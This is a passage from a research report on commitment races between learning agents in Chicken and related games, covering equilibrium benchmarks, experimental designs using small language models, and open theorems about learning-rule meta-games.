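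### What well-informed players would do

This report introduces a simple model as a benchmark for Chicken. Both players swerve until at least one freezes at going straight. If only one freezes, the other sees this and swerves for the rest of the run. If both freeze at the same moment, they crash in every remaining round.

In mild Chicken, two players who both swerve get 3 each, a leader gets 4, a follower gets 1, and players who crash get 0. Let *f* be the probability that each player freezes at the first chance. A player who freezes then earns 4(1 − *f*) per round on average. If there is only one chance to freeze, a player who waits earns *f* + 3(1 − *f*), so freezing and waiting earn the same when *f* is one half.

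If there are many chances, a player who waits may still face a contest later. Waiting then earns *f* + (1 − *f*)*v*, where *v* is the expected payoff per round from carrying on. In equilibrium, *v* must equal 4(1 − *f*). This gives *f* = ¾ and *v* = 1, so players freeze more often at the start and expect no more than a follower gets.

| Game | Payoff if nobody can freeze | Chance of freezing, if there is one opportunity | Chance of freezing at the first of many opportunities | Payoff with many opportunities |
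|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Chicken | 3 | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes (payoffs of 2 and 1), taking turns | 1.5 | 33% | 50% | 1 |
| Harsh Chicken | 0 | 1% | 2% | −1 |

The figures for many opportunities are long-run limits, and they assume that the players cannot agree on who leads. With many opportunities, the chance of freezing equals the earlier threshold for binding blind.

Players in this model would jointly choose never to freeze, so this is a race even though they know everything about the game. Hiding from them which move is which makes it more like Kokotajlo's version. In mild Chicken, an agent that freezes one of the two moves at random while its opponent waits is equally likely to lead or follow, and averages 2.5. A lasting truce would give it 3, but if it expects a race as soon as both agents understand the game, waiting gives it only 1. An agent that fears a later race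 should therefore freeze before it knows what it is committing to.

Agents that respond to the previous round can freeze at tit-for-tat, which is safer. Two agents that do this in mild Chicken get 3 each, and an opponent that has frozen at going straight gains nothing by crashing into a tit-for-tat agent. Early freezing therefore isn't harmful in itself, so the experiment has to record which policy each agent freezes as well as when.

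### What each hypothesis predicts

In the next table, "crash" also covers going to different concerts in Battle of the Sexes and lasting mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Measure | Shapers race | Shapers de-escalate | The game decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing time as the opponent's awareness rises | Earlier in every game | Later, or never | Earlier in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes only |
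| Knowledge when freezing | Falls | Stays the same or rises | Falls in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes only |
| Crash rate | Rises | Falls | Rises in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes only |
| Joint payoff, compared with pairs that can't freeze | Lower | The same or higher | Lower in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes only |
| Effect of hiding the freeze | Agents freeze later | Little change | Agents freeze later in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes only |

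The prisoner's dilemma can therefore be used to distinguish racing from the third hypothesis, and Chicken to distinguish de-escalation from it. Mild Chicken is a better choice than harsh Chicken because it requires fewer agents. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a freezing rate of 50 percent from one of 75 percent in mild Chicken takes about 55 agents per condition, while distinguishing 1 percent from 2 percent in harsh Chicken takes about 2,300.

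Early freezing and frequent crashes wouldn't prove that agents are racing, because the agents might be wrong about their opponents. To check, the experimenter can force one trained agent to freeze ten rounds later than it wants to, with its opponent's rule unchanged. If the delay lowers the agent's payoff, it had a real incentive to hurry. If the payoff rises, the early freeze was a mistake that better training should fix. The experimenter should also train some agents only against naive learners and others against a mixture. If only the first group freezes early, the choice of training partners explains the crashes in the 2026 tournament better than shaping does.

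Varying the learning rates tests whether slowness works as a commitment. In harsh Chicken, the slower of two equally firm learners usually wins without freezing, so the faster one has more to gain from freezing. If faster learners don't freeze sooner, either they haven't learned that they are at a disadvantage or speed matters less than the calculations for naive learners imply.

The choice of a first policy should matter most when agents can't freeze their policies. M-FOS beat LOLA only when it could choose its first policy. That policy may have worked as a commitment because LOLA's update barely responded to it. If the choice still decides matches between learners that adjust their probabilities directly, a head start is valuable even when it doesn't commit either learner to a policy.

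### Running it with language models

The set-up in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* is a good starting point, since it trains a small model on a single graphics card. But pairing two of its shapers wouldn't work, because each updates its weights only at the end of a trial, so neither would face a learning opponent during one. Each agent instead needs two small sets of trainable weights. One updates after every episode and does the ordinary learning. The other updates after the whole trial and learns how to shape the opponent and when to freeze the first set. Twenty episodes per trial would be better than five, which would give the agents few chances to freeze.

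A language model with frozen weights still reacts to its prompt, so experiments should include one condition that freezes only the weights and another that also hides the opponent's actions from the model. If opponents yield only in the second condition, fixed weights are a weaker commitment than they seem.

Models may also recognise a textbook game and repeat what they have read about it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. The effect disappeared with neutral labels. In Battle of the Sexes, when pairs of models coordinated, they nearly always settled on player A's favourite outcome, even though player B knew which outcome it preferred. An experimenter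 who always put the shaper in player A's seat could mistake this bias for leadership by the shaper.

The experiment should use neutral labels and randomly drawn payoffs, and swap which player each model plays. Each model should also be asked in a separate conversation to name the game, so that the experimenter can compare runs where the model recognises the game with runs where it doesn't. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used a similar probe, along with games whose payoffs he had altered so that the familiar answer no longer gave the best payoff. He found that swapping the order of two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

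Another of his tests would be a useful check before any freezing begins. He showed models a fixed series of offers in the ultimatum game, with 40 points guaranteed if they refused, and only one of twelve models started accepting at the right offer. The equivalent in Chicken is to show a model opponents that each go straight with a fixed probability and see whether it starts swerving when that probability is near the mixed equilibrium. A model that fails this test isn't responding to the payoffs, so its freezing times can't be used as evidence about racing.

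When the crash payoff changes, models may also react to the size of the numbers. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same constant changed how often five commercial models cooperated, although the game stayed the same. Each version of Chicken therefore needs a rescaled copy. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that the wording of the instructions and the format of the history can also change results in the prisoner's dilemma. A visible freeze adds a sentence to the opponent's prompt, so the other conditions need an equally long sentence that gives no new information.

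If shapers race under familiar names but not under neutral ones, the result reflects what the models have read. If they race under both, the result is much stronger evidence about deployed agents than anything from small learners.

### Equilibria between learning rules

An experiment can only test the learning rules someone thinks to include, whereas a theorem could cover every rule of a given kind. To prove one, researchers could treat the choice of rule as a meta-game and determine whether it has an equilibrium in which no learner freezes early.

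Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, require the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium, whatever game they turn out to be playing. Their algorithm first tries every combination of moves, which in harsh Chicken means four rounds and one crash. Both players then compute an equilibrium of the game and play it. If one deviates, the other switches to minimising the deviator's payoff. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this works when each player can see the other's moves and payoffs, and that deviating stops being worthwhile reasonably quickly.

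So an equilibrium without early freezing exists, but it depends on a threat. If one player freezes at going straight, the other has to go straight too and lose 100 per round, when it would lose only 1 by swerving. The definition doesn't require this punishment to still be in the player's interest after the freeze. A naive learner wouldn't carry it out, and neither would a shaper that knew of the freeze.

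An active equilibrium has the same gap. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of policies and update rules in which no agent can raise its long-run average reward by changing its own policy or rule. Levi and colleagues point out that this is closely related to an equilibrium of a meta-game over update rules. A companion paper, *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022), gives an example for Bach or Stravinsky in which the players take turns and average 1.5 each.

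Their rule holds up against freezing. If the player who prefers Bach freezes at Bach, the rule keeps the other player at Stravinsky, and both get nothing. If the player who prefers Stravinsky freezes at Stravinsky, the two meet only every second round, and the frozen player averages 1. But in the first case, the player who stays at Stravinsky gives up the 1 it could get by going to Bach, so this equilibrium also relies on a punishment that hurts the punisher.

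Long-run averages are also unaffected by anything temporary, even a long series of crashes, so they favour stubbornness. In Bach or Stravinsky, FURTHER, the learning method in the first of the two papers, played a simple learner that preferred the other concert. FURTHER went to its own favourite and earned nothing until the other learner gave in. A similar method that discounted future rewards often settled for the concert it liked less. Kim and colleagues tested FURTHER against itself only in a game where both players want the same thing. Running two copies against each other in Bach or Stravinsky would show whether either gives in when both are prepared to wait.

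Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study a meta-game among the people who use learning agents. Each user reports costs or preferences to their own agent, and the agents then learn to play from those reports. In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit, and their agents choose how much to produce. If both firms report the truth, each earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8 while the other stays truthful, its agent produces more, the other agent produces less, and the first firm earns 1/32, the same as a Stackelberg leader. When both firms choose their reports strategically, both understate their costs and each earns only 1/50.

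This has the first and fourth marks of a race, but other games turn out differently. In one game where a player has a dominant move, both users end up better off when both misreport. In games like matching pennies, users have an incentive to misreport, but in equilibrium they earn what they would have earned by telling the truth. These results favour the view that whether learners race depends on the game. They don't cover timing, because users report once and simultaneously. If users could choose when to lock in their reports and did so before knowing their own costs, even simple learning agents would have drawn them into a commitment race.

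### The theorems still missing

The most important missing theorem would establish whether shapers can avoid early freezing without relying on threats they wouldn't carry out. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) partly answer this for simpler learners in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*. They consider two players who announce their learning algorithms before a long game, and prove that two algorithms without swap regret (the stronger kind in Xu and colleagues' experiments) can be in equilibrium only if a single outcome gives both players their leader payoffs. The stag hunt has such an outcome, but Chicken, where both would need +1, and Battle of the Sexes don't. In those two games, one player can gain by announcing a fixed strategy instead, which amounts to freezing at the start.

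*Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) shows that a near-leader and a learner without swap regret are always in equilibrium with each other. One frozen agent and one adaptive agent can therefore coexist in Chicken, while two adaptive agents of this kind can't. Neither result covers shapers. In the benchmark model, though, if a player is sure that the other won't freeze yet, it will freeze immediately, because leading has the highest payoff in the game. Shapers could be an exception, for example if they could credibly punish a freeze or if freezing in ignorance lowered their payoff enough. A theorem showing this would remove the main theoretical reason to expect races in Chicken. A proof that there is no exception would mean that developers have to prevent races by restricting how agents can bind themselves.

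*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) constructs learning algorithms that stay in equilibrium even if agents fail to follow them for a finite time. This result can be used to study the milder case of temporary lock-in, but permanent lock-in needs a different result because the failure never ends.

A second theorem should establish what changes when agents can't see each other's learning rules. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that hiding payoffs can make equilibrium impossible. In their example, player 1's payoffs are the same in two games, but player 2 has a different dominant move in each. If player 1 can't see player 2's payoffs, player 2 can act in the second game as if it were playing the first, which raises its own payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers player 1's from 6 to 1. A learner could similarly pretend to be frozen. Hidden rules might therefore make real freezing pointless,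 because nobody would believe it, or make pretending so common that agents look for stronger ways to bind themselves. If a theorem showed that hidden rules remove the incentive to freeze, making AI agents more transparent to each other could start races that hidden rules would have prevented.

Hidden information also affects how long an agent should wait before freezing. Brown and colleagues show that a player who doesn't know its opponent's payoffs can find its leader strategy by playing against a learner. In some games, this takes a manageable number of rounds against any learner without swap regret, but exponentially many (in the number of moves) against another common type of learner. Against the second type, an agent must either freeze before it knows its leader strategy or hardly ever freeze. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) cites a case in which no equilibrium of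 the repeated game gives a learner the leader payoff it could expect in a single round.

The last theorem would extend the results on chosen learning rates to shapers. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model of firms assumes naive learners, whose prices always end up low. Two LOLA learners can behave quite differently with the same profits. If *x* and *y* are the chances that the two firms price high, and *a* is the look-ahead rate, the exact LOLA slope for firm 1 is

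*y* − 2 + *a*(2*x* + 8)

When both chances are 0.9, a naive learner's slope is −1.1, so it cuts its price. A LOLA learner with a look-ahead rate of 0.2 has a slope of +0.86, so it raises its price. Two of these LOLA learners end up always pricing high and earning 8 each, whereas two naive learners would end up earning −1 each.

The learning rate then determines how quickly prices rise instead of how quickly they fall, so the proofs about which rates firms prefer no longer apply. Developers of shapers would also have to choose a look-ahead rate, and in Chicken an agent with an inaccurate one can win. If the meta-game had an equilibrium at moderate values of both rates, developers could choose their settings without racing. If each developer always wanted a higher look-ahead rate than the other, the developers would race each other before their agents met.
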